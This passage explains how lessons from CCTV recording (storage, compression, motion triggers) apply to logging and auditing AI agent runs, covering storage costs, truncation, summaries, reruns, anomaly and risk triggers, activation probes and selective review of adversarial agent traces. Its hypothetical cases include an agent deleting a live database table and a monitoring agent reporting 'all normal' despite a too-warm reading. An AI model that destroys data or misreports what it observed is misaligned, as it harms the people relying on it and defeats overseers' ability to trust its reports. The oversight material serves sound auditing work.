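A million-token run contains about 4 MB of text if the logger stores each token once. According to Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*, Amazon's standard cloud storage in Virginia starts at $0.023 per GB per month. At that price, keeping the run costs about a tenth of a cent a year. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists monthly rates of about $0.020 per GB for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive storage. Archive storage suits records that an auditor may never open, but Google charges $0.05 per GB to retrieve them and bills for at least a year of storage.

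Generating the text costs far more than storing it. Even at only $1 per million tokens, producing the run would cost as much as about 900 years of storage. The real gap is probably wider, because the model processes much of the same text again at every call.

Storage costs more when a log is split into many small files. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes to standard storage, so saving 1,000 steps as separate files would cost as much as storing their text for five years. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* page, some cheaper storage classes also bill every file under 128 KB as if it were 128 KB. If a separate machine receives the entries to guard against tampering, it can combine them into one file after the run.

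Organisations that buy their own disks are paying more than they did a year ago, although Cohen and colleagues expected in 2009 that falling prices would make storage less of a constraint. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of both hard drives and solid-state drives. Gear Live (2026) puts the price of an 8 TB hard drive at about $400, up from $200 a year earlier. Prices for business systems have also risen, and *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports increases of up to 40% on one supplier's hard-drive products.

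The price increase matters to the custody suite, which needs a drive of about 8 TB to store one month of video. It makes little difference for text, because the same drive could hold two million of the million-token runs, so the increase adds about a hundredth of a cent to the cost of storing each run.

### Screenshots and activations

Some agents operate a computer through its screen and receive a screenshot after each action. These pictures fit the CCTV formula directly, with agents in place of cameras. Suppose a company has 100 such agents working around the clock, each receiving a 500 kB screenshot every five seconds, or 0.2 per second. Over 31 days, they would produce:

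500 × 0.2 × 100 × 24 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000 × 31 = 26,784 GB

The screenshot size is an assumption, and smaller or more heavily compressed screenshots would reduce the total in proportion. With these figures, each agent produces 100 kB per second, slightly less than half the output of one camera in the custody suite.

Activations are much larger. They are the numbers computed inside a model for each token it processes, and researchers can examine them for information that does not appear in the text. A large model has many layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, each stored in two bytes:

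80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

A million-token run would therefore produce about 1.3 TB, over 300,000 times as much as its text. Four such runs would fill the disk that holds a month of video from all eight custody cameras. This figure includes only one list of numbers per layer, and a model also computes others.

The table compares the three kinds of data for one run and for 10,000 runs a day kept for 31 days. It assumes that each run has a million tokens and 1,000 screenshots of 500 kB each, and that storage costs $0.023 per GB per month with no bulk discount.

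| Kind of data | One run | Monthly cost of one run | 10,000 runs a day for 31 days | Monthly cost of them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, stored once | 4 MB | $0.0001 | 1.2 TB | $29 |
| Screenshots | 500 MB | $0.01 | 155 TB | $3,600 |
| Activations | 1.3 TB | $30 | 406,000 TB | $9.3 million |

At the same rate, storing the custody suite's 5,142 GB would cost $118 a month. Storage therefore does not limit text logging as it does video, even for an organisation that makes 10,000 long runs a day, as long as its software does not repeatedly save the same history. Screenshots take up enough space that a company with many screen-using agents would have to make the same choices about picture size, frame rate and retention as a CCTV owner. The limit is far tighter for activations than for video, and hardly any organisation could record them continuously for every run.

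Unlike video, activations can often be computed again. Putting the complete text through the same model produces nearly the same numbers, so an organisation can store the text of every run and compute activations only for the runs it investigates. This works only while the model's weights still exist and only for those with access to them, which for most commercial models means the provider. The stored text must also include any instructions the provider added.

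## Reducing detail: compression, truncation and summaries

A CCTV owner whose disk is too small can record every moment in less detail instead of choosing which moments to keep. Developers do something similar when they log only the outline of each agent step, cut long tool outputs or replace a run with a summary. These methods save space, but they can remove details that an investigator later needs.

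### How video shrinks

A recorder can store fewer frames per second, use fewer pixels per frame or compress frames more heavily. Halving the frame rate halves the result of the CCTV formula, but a fast-moving person may appear in only a few frames.

Recording a picture with fewer pixels makes the people in it harder to identify. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a viewer should be able to identify someone who fills 38% of the height of a 1080p picture. In the much smaller CIF format, the person would have to fill 139% of the height, so their whole body would not fit in the picture. They offer these percentages as targets, not minimum standards.

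Lossy compression discards detail. Most recorders use it because lossless compression, which preserves every pixel, saves less space. Heavy lossy compression makes the picture blocky or smeared, depending on the method.

Encoders that store an occasional full frame and only the differences in between use interframe coding. The full frames are called I-frames. P-frames record differences from earlier frames, while B-frames can also refer to later ones. Suppose a full picture of an empty room takes 60 kB and each set of differences takes 2 kB. With one I-frame in every 32 frames, the group takes:

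60 + 31 × 2 = 122 kB

Storing 32 full pictures would take 1,920 kB, about 16 times as much. The saving is smaller if the camera turns or stores a picture only occasionally, because consecutive pictures then have less in common.

### Still scenes and motion triggers

If recording an empty room takes almost no storage, an owner has little reason to use a motion trigger. But in the example above, the I-frame makes up nearly half of the data even though nothing in the room has changed. An encoder could save more space by storing I-frames less often while the scene is still.

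The camera maker Axis (2026) does this in its Zipstream encoder, which also compresses areas without motion more heavily and can drop frames when little is happening. In Axis's own tests of constant recording, Zipstream reduced the data by 25% for a well-lit scene with occasional motion and by 99.7% for a night scene with very infrequent motion. The night scene also used much stronger settings, so the difference is not due to the scene alone.

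Another maker's test results, in *Summary of Smart Streaming on H.265 IP Cameras* (2017), allow a fairer comparison between still and busy scenes. These are the data rates for a 2-megapixel camera in an office, using the H.265 video standard:

| Scene | Adaptive mode off | Adaptive mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 1.71 Mbit/s | 0.53 Mbit/s |
| Busy | 2.19 Mbit/s | 2.14 Mbit/s |

With the adaptive mode off, video of the still office used 78% as much data as video of the busy one. Across all the cameras and video standards in the office test, the figure ranged from 61% to 92%. Ordinary interframe coding therefore saved much less on still scenes than the simple example suggests, probably because of regular I-frames and random noise in the picture.

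Suppose this office is busy for two hours a day and has no movement for the other 22. Continuous recording would take 18.9 GB a day with the adaptive mode off and 7.2 GB with it on. A perfect motion trigger would need only about 2 GB in either case. The adaptive mode reduces the trigger's possible saving from about 17 GB a day to 5 GB, which weakens the case for a trigger but doesn't remove it.

An adaptive encoder also relies on motion detection, but its errors are less serious. Axis warns that a small, distant moving object might not get the full frame rate. The recording would then show the object in fewer frames, whereas a motion-triggered recorder that missed the same movement would store nothing.

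### Choosing quality before storage

*Police requirements for CCTV systems* advises owners not to reduce video quality to fit the disk or record for longer. An investigator cannot recover a face that the recorder has blurred, and the guidance warns owners not to expect digital zoom to add detail. Owners should decide what they need to see, test whether the recorded video shows it, and then buy enough storage.

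Recorder settings can encourage the opposite approach. Cohen and colleagues warn that "Best Storage usually means Worst Image Quality". They also see no point in buying an expensive high-resolution camera and then compressing its pictures heavily, since a cheaper camera with less compression could give similar results.

Exporting the video can reduce its quality again. If the export software converts the file with a different lossy method, the new file may keep the first method's distortions and add others. The police therefore ask for video in its original format, with no further compression.

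### Logs without content

The most drastic way to shorten an agent's log is to keep only metadata, such as times and model names, and leave out the text of each step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, makes this the default in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A span is a record of one operation, such as a model call.

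Under these conventions, a logger can record which model the program requested, which model produced the response, the settings, the number of tokens and any error. For a tool call, it can record the tool's name and an identifier. It should not record instructions, inputs, outputs, or a tool's arguments or results unless the developer opts in.

The default log is like a CCTV recorder's event log kept without the video. For the warehouse run, it would show four successful calls to a database tool. An auditor could tell when the agent ran and which model it used, but not which tables it deleted, what the employee had asked for or whether the agent had received a warning.

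OpenTelemetry gives storage costs and privacy as reasons for the default. Cost is a weak reason because text is cheap to store, but privacy is a better one because prompts often contain personal data, and the engineers who monitor a system may not need to read them.

For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. This could protect privacy without losing the evidence, because engineers could use the metadata every day and auditors could open the content when they needed it. The conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate repository, so developers should check the default in the version they install.

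### Cutting long tool outputs

Some developers keep the content but shorten any tool output above a certain length. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Patient, Different Order*, which tested agents that order medical tests, medicines and referrals in a simulated hospital system. They cut responses from the patient records at 6,000 characters because longer ones could exceed the models' context windows. The truncation affected 65 of 1,000 runs.

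The researchers logged every cut, so they could check whether the missing text had caused errors. They ran each task five times with identical inputs. In one set of tests, the agent completed 26 tasks inconsistently, placing an order in some runs but not in others. Seven of the 72 runs without an order included a shortened response, compared with two of the 58 runs with an order. The cuts may have caused some of those seven omissions, but they cannot explain the other 65.

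In this experiment, the model received the same shortened text that appeared in the log, so the log accurately recorded the model's input. Shortening only the log is worse, because the auditor then has less information than the agent had. If the logger cut off the warehouse's list of tables before the entry for temp_readings, nobody could tell from the log whether the agent had received the time of the last write.

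Yu and colleagues found an example of this in InfiAgent. Its debug log contains shortened outputs, and an auditor can rebuild the conversation only because the program also stores a raw trace.

A logger that has to cut an output should record the full output's length and hash. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a copy found elsewhere matches the original, though not to restore the missing text. Keeping the beginning and the end of the output would also help, since error messages often come last.

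### Replacing a run with a summary

Truncation removes text from a known place, but a summary can omit anything, and this includes the summaries of reasoning that providers write. A summary written by a model may also contain errors. An auditor who had only a summary of the warehouse run could not recover the exact commands or tell whether the summariser had missed the recent write.

The shortest summary is a verdict, such as "failed", which can hide differences between runs. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, with their larger model at a fairly random setting, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 tasks. In all 43, its orders differed across five runs under identical conditions, but in 22 of them the benchmark gave all five runs a failing verdict. From the verdicts alone, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had ordered the wrong thing, sent the order to the wrong address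 or ordered nothing.

Many agent programs also summarise their history during a long run to make room for new text, which engineers call compaction. If the logger saves only the latest version of the history, the original steps are lost. If it then summarises that version, it loses more detail, as happens when a video is compressed twice. The log should include both the original steps and the program's summary, because the summary shows what the model had available after compaction.

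### LiteTrajEval

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to shorten a run. LiteTrajEval, a system built at Huawei, reduces each run to a fixed length (50,000 characters in the experiments) while trying to preserve evidence of failure. A model called the judge then reads the shortened version and reports where the run went wrong.

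Before the system goes into use, a model examines past tool outputs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. Ordinary software applies these rules to each new run and marks every step as "ok", "warning" or "error". It then shortens the run in four stages:

1. It rewrites structured outputs, such as tables, in a more compact format.
2. It replaces text that repeats an earlier step with a short reference.
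3. If the run is still too long, it shortens the longest outputs from "ok" steps, then from "warning" steps and finally from "error" steps. Each group has a minimum length, which is highest for errors.
4. If the run still exceeds the limit, it cuts off the excess.

Suppose there is room for 12,000 characters of output. Two "ok" steps have outputs of 10,000 and 6,000 characters, and an "error" step has one of 3,000. The software cuts the longest output to 6,000, then cuts both "ok" outputs to 4,500 each. The total is now 12,000, and the error output is intact.

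To decide which passages of an output to keep, the software repeatedly chooses the passage *u* with the highest score:

score(*u*) = λ × sim(*u*, *a*) − (1 − λ) × max sim(*u*, *v*)

Here, *a* is the text of the task and the step's input, *v* is any passage already chosen, and sim measures how similar two texts are. The formula favours passages relevant to the task and penalises repetition, and λ sets the balance between the two.

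Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a system that calls a model several times per run. They used 44 failed runs in the style of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and 29 from τ-retail, a simulated customer service desk. Human reviewers had marked where each run failed. With GPT-5-mini as the model in both systems, the results were:

| Measure | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
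| Magentic-One: runs with a failure detected | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Magentic-One: failures located within three steps | 45.4% | 83.1% |
| τ-retail: runs with a failure detected | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| τ-retail: failures located within three steps | 59.2% | 82.1% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Time for all 73 runs | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes |

The location figures include only runs in which the system detected a failure. Every run in the test had failed, so the results do not show how often the judge would report a problem in a successful run.

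They also don't show how much evidence the shortening removed, because the researchers did not give the same judge the uncut runs. The average τ-retail run had only 35,870 characters, which is within the limit. The Magentic-One runs are a better test because they averaged 82,607 characters, and the longest had 360,899.

In a τ-retail case similar to the warehouse deletion, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order. The tool worked normally, so no error message revealed the mistake. LiteTrajEval's judge found it, but the rules for marking steps, used on their own, detected a failure in only 31% of τ-retail runs and 57% of Magentic-One runs.

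Those rules determine which outputs the software shortens first. The warehouse agent's commands all succeeded, so the rules would probably mark its steps as "ok", and a long list of tables would be among the first outputs to be shortened. But LiteTrajEval shortens only the judge's copy, so a company can use it to find suspicious runs and still keep the full records for an auditor.

### Recomputing instead of storing

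A company can run an agent again, which isn't possible with the events a security camera records. It might therefore save only the inputs, the model's version and the random seed, and recompute everything else when an auditor asks. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator a model uses to choose tokens.

Whether this works depends on the part of the record. Yu and colleagues separate a model's decisions and the observations it receives from data that the agent program derives from them, such as snapshots. Extending this to activations gives:

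| Part of the record | Can the company regenerate it? |
|---|---|
| Activations | Nearly exactly, from the full text and the same model |
| Snapshots of the message history | Yes, from the individual messages |
| Duplicate content | Yes, from one copy, as in lossless deduplication |
| The model's outputs, including its reasoning and tool calls | Not reliably |
| Responses from databases, websites and people | Often not |

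Requesting the warehouse's list of tables again would not return the original list, because temp_readings no longer exists. A website may also have changed since the run, and a person may give a different answer. The log therefore needs to contain the original responses, even if the company plans to run the model again.

Yu and colleagues class summaries as derived data, but a model that summarizes the same material twice may produce different text. If the agent relied on a summary, the log should include that summary as originally written.

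### How far repeated runs differ

Developers can make a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice, repeated runs of an agent often diverge, even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks. They tested three models in two agent programs, and ran each combination on every task ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

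These early differences can change the outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

The cause is partly rounding. Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. A tiny difference may be enough to make another token the most probable.

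Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether identical calls give identical answers, using two small models on their own machine. When the machine handled one request at a time at temperature zero, 20 identical calls always gave the same answer. When it handled other requests as well, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one answer. An organisation with a dedicated machine may therefore be able to repeat a model call exactly, but a customer of a shared service cannot rely on doing so. Saving the seed doesn't guarantee the same result either, as OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return it.

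*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how the probabilities of individual tokens vary between processors and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun is therefore most likely to depart from the original at tokens with probabilities in that middle range. If the warehouse agent was almost equally likely to delete temp_readings or ask the employee about it, it could easily ask in a rerun, and that would not be evidence that the log of the deletion was wrong.

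An auditor who has the full text can avoid this problem by running it through the model again and calculating how probable the recorded choice was, which doesn't require the model to repeat that choice. The probability would still vary slightly between machines, but the auditor could tell an almost certain deletion from an unlikely one.

### When a provider retires a model

Once a provider withdraws a model, its customers can no longer run it. The provider may still be able to run it if it keeps the weights and compatible software, but an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation. A company that saved only the inputs and settings then loses access to the rest of the record, even if its own retention period has years left.

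Running the provider's newer model instead could show whether the current agent would delete the table, but not why the old one did.

The organisation can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, has 123 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 246 GB, which would cost about $6 a month to store at the cloud price used earlier. One copy is enough for every run that uses the model, but the organisation also needs to preserve the software that runs it and have access to suitable processors.

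## How a trigger selects what to record

A recorder can save space without reducing quality by storing some moments in full and discarding the rest. It then depends on its trigger to choose the right moments. A typical trigger computes a score from the incoming frames and starts recording when the score exceeds a threshold.

### From pixels to a score

A computer treats a black-and-white frame as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Frame differencing, the simplest method, compares each frame with the one before and counts the pixels that have changed by more than a set amount, *T*:

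score = (number of pixels where |*I*ₜ − *I*ₜ₋₁| > *T*) ÷ (total number of pixels)

Here, *I*ₜ is a pixel's brightness in the current frame and *I*ₜ₋₁ is its brightness in the previous one.

Suppose a person in a dark coat enters a corridor with pale walls. Where the coat covers the wall, the brightness falls from 180 to 60, a change of 120. A cloud passing the window dims the rest of the wall from 180 to 170. If *T* is 30, the software counts the pixels where the coat appears and ignores those dimmed by the cloud. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, 3,000 changed pixels give a score of about 1%, so a recorder with a threshold of 0.5% would start recording.

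If the person stops to read a notice, consecutive frames become almost identical and the score drops to nearly zero. Background subtraction reduces this problem by comparing each frame with a stored picture of the empty corridor. The software has to keep updating that picture because daylight changes and people move furniture. One way is to mix in a little of every new frame:

*B*ₜ = (1 − α) × *B*ₜ₋₁ + α × *I*ₜ

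*B*ₜ is the pixel's brightness in the background picture, and α sets how quickly the background changes. With an α of 0.01, the difference between a motionless coat and the background shrinks by 1% per frame. It starts at 120 and falls below 30 after 138 frames, or 11.5 seconds at twelve frames per second. After that, the person counts as background. More elaborate versions, such as MOG2, store several typical brightness levels for each pixel, so a pixel that alternates between leaf and sky can count as background in both states.

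An object detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to find things such as people and cars. It processes each frame separately and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The trigger can use the highest confidence for any person or vehicle as its score. Someone standing still can therefore score as highly as someone walking, but running the network takes far more computation than subtracting one frame from another.

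### Setting the threshold

A low threshold gives high recall, which is the share of important events that get recorded. It also causes more false triggers, where the trigger fires when nothing of interest has happened. Raising the threshold reduces both recall and false triggers.

Frigate's *Tuning Motion Detection*, part of the manual for an open-source video recorder, explains how to find a compromise. The user first sets how much a pixel's brightness must change to count (*T* in the formula above, 30 by default). The software may miss a brown dog in front of a brown fence if this is set high, or respond to shadows and blowing grass if it is set low. The user then sets the smallest patch of changed pixels that counts as motion. A large minimum filters out leaves, but the software may not detect a distant person until they come closer.

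Users can also mask areas where something moves regularly, such as a tree or the on-screen clock. But settings chosen on a sunny, windy day may not be sensitive enough on a still, cloudy one, and some cameras need separate settings for the night.

### A comparison of triggers

In *Smart Surveillance*, Alve and Siddique (2024) tested several triggers on the same video, which had seven scenes from fixed cameras, with 5,800 frames and 27 events. The results below come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which first appeared in December 2024. Every trigger used the same rule, which kept one second of video before each firing and two seconds after.

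A new camera's owner has no labelled video of that scene to tune a trigger on. To imitate this, the researchers chose each trigger's threshold using six of the scenes and tested it on the seventh, then repeated the process for every scene. These are four of the results:

| Trigger | Idle frames stored | Event frames stored | Events fully captured | Idle frames stored when the camera shakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
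| Frame differencing | 36.9% | 93.6% | 22 of 27 | 100% |
| Background subtraction (MOG2) | 56.1% | 97.6% | 26 of 27 | 97.2% |
| Detector on every 8th frame | 28.2% | 99.7% | 26 of 27 | 28.3% |
| Detector on every 16th frame when the scene is empty, every 8th when occupied | 26.4% | 99.5% | 26 of 27 | 26.6% |

The motion-based triggers tested stored 36–89% of idle frames, and the detector-based ones stored 19–28%. Slight simulated camera shake made four of the motion triggers store 97–100% of idle frames. Shake moves every edge in the picture to different pixels, so the software registers change almost everywhere, but the detector can still classify the picture as containing no person. A simulated change in lighting raised the share of idle frames that frame differencing stored from 37% to 54%.

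Motion thresholds transferred poorly between scenes. Choosing thresholds on the test scene itself reduced MOG2's idle storage from 56% to 40%, but the detector's only from 28% to 23%. This supports Frigate's advice to tune motion settings for each camera.

The detector's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. On the two-core processor used in the test, it took about 74 milliseconds to examine a frame, so a single camera recording twelve frames per second would have kept it busy almost constantly. Running it on every eighth frame reduced the average to 9.8 milliseconds per frame. Another way to save computation is to run the detector only after simpler software has found motion, as Frigate does. In this test, that took more computation than skipping frames and was less robust.

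### Storage and missed events

Alve and Siddique conclude that a fragile trigger uses extra storage rather than missing events. Their data largely support this. Frame differencing fired at least once during all 27 events, so the recorder kept at least part of each, though it fully captured only 22. The detector on every eighth frame did better on average but never fired during one four-second event, a car seen from directly above. MOG2 stored only 74% of a 27-second event in which a person stood still at a table, probably because it had begun to classify the person as background.

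However, recording too much can also lose events when the disk has a fixed size, because new video overwrites old. Cohen and colleagues warn about flickering lights for this reason. In the custody suite with two-speed cameras, the owner would buy a 527 GB disk to keep 31 days of video. If a faulty light kept all eight cameras at the higher rate, they would produce 166 GB a day, and the recorder would start overwriting after about three days. The police would then find only the last three days of video, even though the trigger had caught every event that month.

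An owner might set the trigger to ignore the disturbance, but this can also lose events. Frigate has an optional setting that discards motion when more than a chosen share of the picture changes at once, as in a lightning storm. The recorder then stores nothing for that frame, and the manual warns that this could miss something important, such as activity while the camera is turning. If every frame matters, the manual suggests leaving the setting off and accepting some useless clips.

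The test is very small, with 5,800 frames covering about eight minutes at twelve frames per second. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the share fully captured runs from 63% to 92% for frame differencing and from 82% to 99% for the detector. These intervals overlap, so the detector's advantage in capturing events could be partly luck. The difference in storage under camera shake is much too large to be luck, but the shake was digital and the test included no rain or night scenes.

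The clips are also unusually busy. The detector stored 80% of the video, so an owner with similar scenes would save only a fifth of the disk space. A back corridor might be empty for 23 hours a day, and the researchers recommend repeating the test on recordings with hours of idle time. The detector would probably store a much smaller share of the idle frames in such recordings, because most of the idle frames it stored in the test came from the two seconds it kept after each event.

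Ecologists have long compared triggered and continuous recording, and some have found that triggers miss many events. For *A comparison of camera trap and permanent recording video camera efficiency*, Jumeau, Petrod and Handrich (2017) placed six camera traps in three wildlife tunnels under a French road, each beside a video camera that recorded the same view continuously. A camera trap takes photographs when its infrared sensor detects a warm, moving body. Over 64 days, the traps missed 17% of events involving medium-sized mammals and 43.6% of those involving mice, voles and other small mammals.

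False triggers made up 3.8% of the total, but the continuous video showed that animals had caused 85% of them without appearing in the photographs. Someone with only the photographs would have attributed these to a faulty sensor.

*Limitations of recreational camera traps* found an even higher rate of missed events.

*Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* compared triggered cameras with cameras that took pictures at regular intervals. The triggered cameras missed up to 68% of verified animal activity. Their sensors work best when an animal is more than 5°C warmer or cooler than its surroundings. Pixel-based triggers don't have this limitation, so the percentages don't apply to CCTV, but the same method can be used there. An owner can learn a trigger's recall only by recording everything for a while and checking what the trigger would have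 left out.

A trigger can greatly reduce the amount of footage recorded when little happens. *Home security cameras as a tool for behavior observations and science affordability* describes 96 hours of recording in which only 1.8% of the continuous footage contained animal behaviour. The continuous camera captured 85 events and a triggered camera captured 70, a difference that could be due to chance.

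Time-lapse recording, which takes pictures at fixed intervals, is a compromise between continuous and motion-triggered recording. In *Motion detection or time-lapse*, a study of breeding geese, time-lapse cameras recorded geese in 836 two-hour periods and motion-triggered cameras in 631, even though the triggered cameras ran for more periods. The time-lapse cameras stored nearly four times as many images.

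### What counts as motion for an agent

An agent's developers have to decide what kind of change should start a recording, because its log contains no pixels to compare. The trigger could depend on the type of action, a departure from past runs or a model's estimate of risk.

A trigger based on action type fires when the agent requests a listed action, such as a database write, a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company. A CCTV recorder works similarly when it starts because a sensor detects an open door. The rule takes little computation and is easy to explain to an auditor. In the warehouse run, it would fire on all three deletions, including the one that removed temp_readings.

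Actions of this kind are a small part of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A trigger that fired only on those calls would skip more than 99% of steps. But if the calls were scattered at random, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one:

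1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55

A company that stored the whole run whenever the trigger fired would then save less than half its storage space. The real saving would probably be greater, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of task. If the company stored only the call that fired the trigger, it would save far more space but lose the steps that explain that call, including the warehouse tool's list of tables.

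Lists of important actions often leave out reads. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that work comparing tool calls often ignores reads because they do not change the system. But an auditor would want to know that an agent had opened a patient's medical record without permission, even if the agent changed nothing. The agent's own record may also omit what its helper scripts do, and a trigger that relies on that record would miss those actions too.

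An anomaly trigger compares each run with earlier ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of security risks in AI agents, suggests building a profile of which tools an agent uses, how often it calls them, with what arguments and at what cost. Each deployment needs its own profile, just as each camera needs its own threshold. A simple score for any of these measures is:

*z* = (*x* − μ) ÷ σ

Here, *x* is the value for the current run, μ is the average of past runs and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. If the warehouse agent averages six tool calls per run with a standard deviation of two, a run that gets stuck in a loop and makes 40 calls scores 17. The run that deleted temp_readings made four calls, so it scores −1, which is within the normal range.

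This is the agent equivalent of background subtraction, and it has similar problems. If an agent has made the same mistake in every run for months, the mistake is part of the background. An update to the model or its tools could act like camera shake, making every run look different from the profile. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failures and odd reasoning, but they also ask experts to inspect a regular sample of runs, which can reveal problems that the alerts do not cover.

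The third option is to have a model read each step and rate its risk. Like an object detector, the model can respond to what something is instead of how much has changed. Anthropic used Claude this way to score tool calls from 1 to 10. Among groups of similar calls, the average score was 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications and 1.7 for sending meeting reminders. A trigger that fired at 4 or above would store a medical-record retrieval with that group's average score. A list of writes and deletions would miss the same call because it changes nothing.

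Each score was based on a single call, so it could not reflect how one action built on another. A model given only the command to delete temp_readings might reasonably rate it as routine cleanup. If it were also given the employee's request and the list of tables, it could connect the deletion to a sensor that had written to the table a minute earlier.

| Trigger | Closest CCTV method | In the warehouse run | Main weakness |
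|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Door sensor | Fires on all three deletions | Misses anything not on the list |
| Anomaly | Background subtraction | Probably does not fire on the number of calls | Treats a repeated mistake as normal |
| Model's judgement | Object detector | Could pick out temp_readings, given enough context | Costs much more to run |

Developers can combine these triggers, but they should test the combination. When Alve and Siddique started recording if either the detector or MOG2 fired, the number of fully captured events fell from 26 to 24. This happened because the software chose new thresholds for the pair. It made the detector stricter because MOG2 could compensate on the training scenes, but MOG2 did not compensate on new scenes. If the thresholds are left unchanged, a second trigger can add recordings but cannot remove any.

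### No idle state

An empty corridor has a natural idle state that nobody has to define, and almost any departure from it is worth recording. An agent has no such state during a run because every step is an action. In Alve and Siddique's test, the CCTV scene most like an agent's log shows people and machinery moving continuously. That scene had few idle frames, and every trigger with results for individual scenes stored between 79% and 100% of them.

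A trigger for agents therefore has to distinguish one kind of activity from another, but harmful steps can look routine. The warehouse agent's three deletions differed only in the table's name. One was harmful because of a fact about the warehouse that did not appear in the command.

An omission is even harder to catch, because there may be no step for a trigger to examine. Suppose the warehouse also has an agent that checks the temperature readings every hour and sends a warning if a cold store gets too warm. One night it reads 9°C, which is too warm, but writes "all normal" and stops. It hasn't deleted anything or contacted anyone, so a trigger based on action type doesn't fire. The run looks like hundreds of earlier ones, so an anomaly trigger may not fire either.

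Software can sometimes detect an omission. If the company knows that a reading above 5°C should always lead to a warning, a rule can fire when no warning follows within five minutes. But somebody has to anticipate the duty and write the rule. Huo and colleagues mention a related problem, in which an agent fails to use an available tool. This failure may not be visible in the final answer, but it can be found in the full record.

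*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a more general method that examines a model's activations before it acts. One probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the activations, estimates whether the model needs a tool. Another estimates the risk of the next tool call. If the first probe indicates that the model needs a tool but the model doesn't plan to call one, the software can pause the agent or ask a person to review the run. This could make some omissions detectable, though only to an organisation with access to the model's activations. It would also depend on the model having some internal sign that it needed the tool, which an agent that had misread 9°C as safe might lack.

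### Triggering review instead of storage

A trigger can also select what someone examines while the recorder stores everything. For example, Cohen and colleagues describe CCTV control rooms where the screens stay blank until an alarm goes off, then show the relevant camera. The operator can do other work in the meantime, but the room needs enough screens for several alarms at once.

Operators can also apply a motion threshold to footage they have already recorded. Milestone Systems' *Motion search thresholds* explains how users of its video software search a recording for movement in a chosen part of the picture. A lower threshold usually produces more results. If the first search finds nothing, an investigator can lower the threshold and search again, because the software has not deleted anything. This doesn't work when the threshold controls storage, because footage that fell below it was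 never saved.

Storing all of an agent's text is usually cheaper than having a model select what to keep, because having a model read a run costs far more than storing its text. Activations are an exception. They take up so much space that a company could reasonably pay to have a model read the text and decide whether to keep the activations.

Reviewing every action an agent takes is expensive enough to justify reviewing only some of them, though this detects fewer harmful runs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system developed at Purdue University in which simple rules select some of an agent's actions and a model reviews only those. In a test on 149 recorded runs, the system used 69% fewer tokens than full review and detected 72.8% of harmful runs, compared with 81.5% for full review.

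Selective review also produced fewer false alarms, flagging 5.9% of harmless runs instead of 11.8%. At a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day, people would have about 590 false flags to check instead of 1,180. Whether this justifies the lower detection rate depends on how much harm a missed run could do and how quickly somebody needs to stop it.

The Purdue system logs every event, whether or not the rules select it for review, and stores the log where the agent cannot change it. When selective review misses a harmful run, the company loses the chance to stop it in time but still has the evidence. If a customer complains a month later, an auditor can read the whole run or give it to a better model. If the same rules had controlled storage, there would be no record of the parts they skipped.

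## Recording first and selecting later

A recorder can record first and decide later what to keep. It can store everything for a short time and then delete most of it, or store a little of everything and add detail when a trigger fires. CCTV makers use several designs of this kind, and software engineers have developed similar ones to follow requests through large websites.

### The pre-event buffer

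If a burglar climbs through a window and the detector fires only when they are halfway across the room, the video won't show which window they used. Cohen and colleagues suggest solving this with a pre-event buffer, where the recorder briefly stores all video and overwrites it unless the trigger fires.

A common way to build one is a ring buffer, a fixed number of slots that the recorder fills in rotation. Suppose a camera stores twelve frames per second and its owner wants the ten seconds before each event. The buffer then needs 120 slots, numbered 0 to 119:

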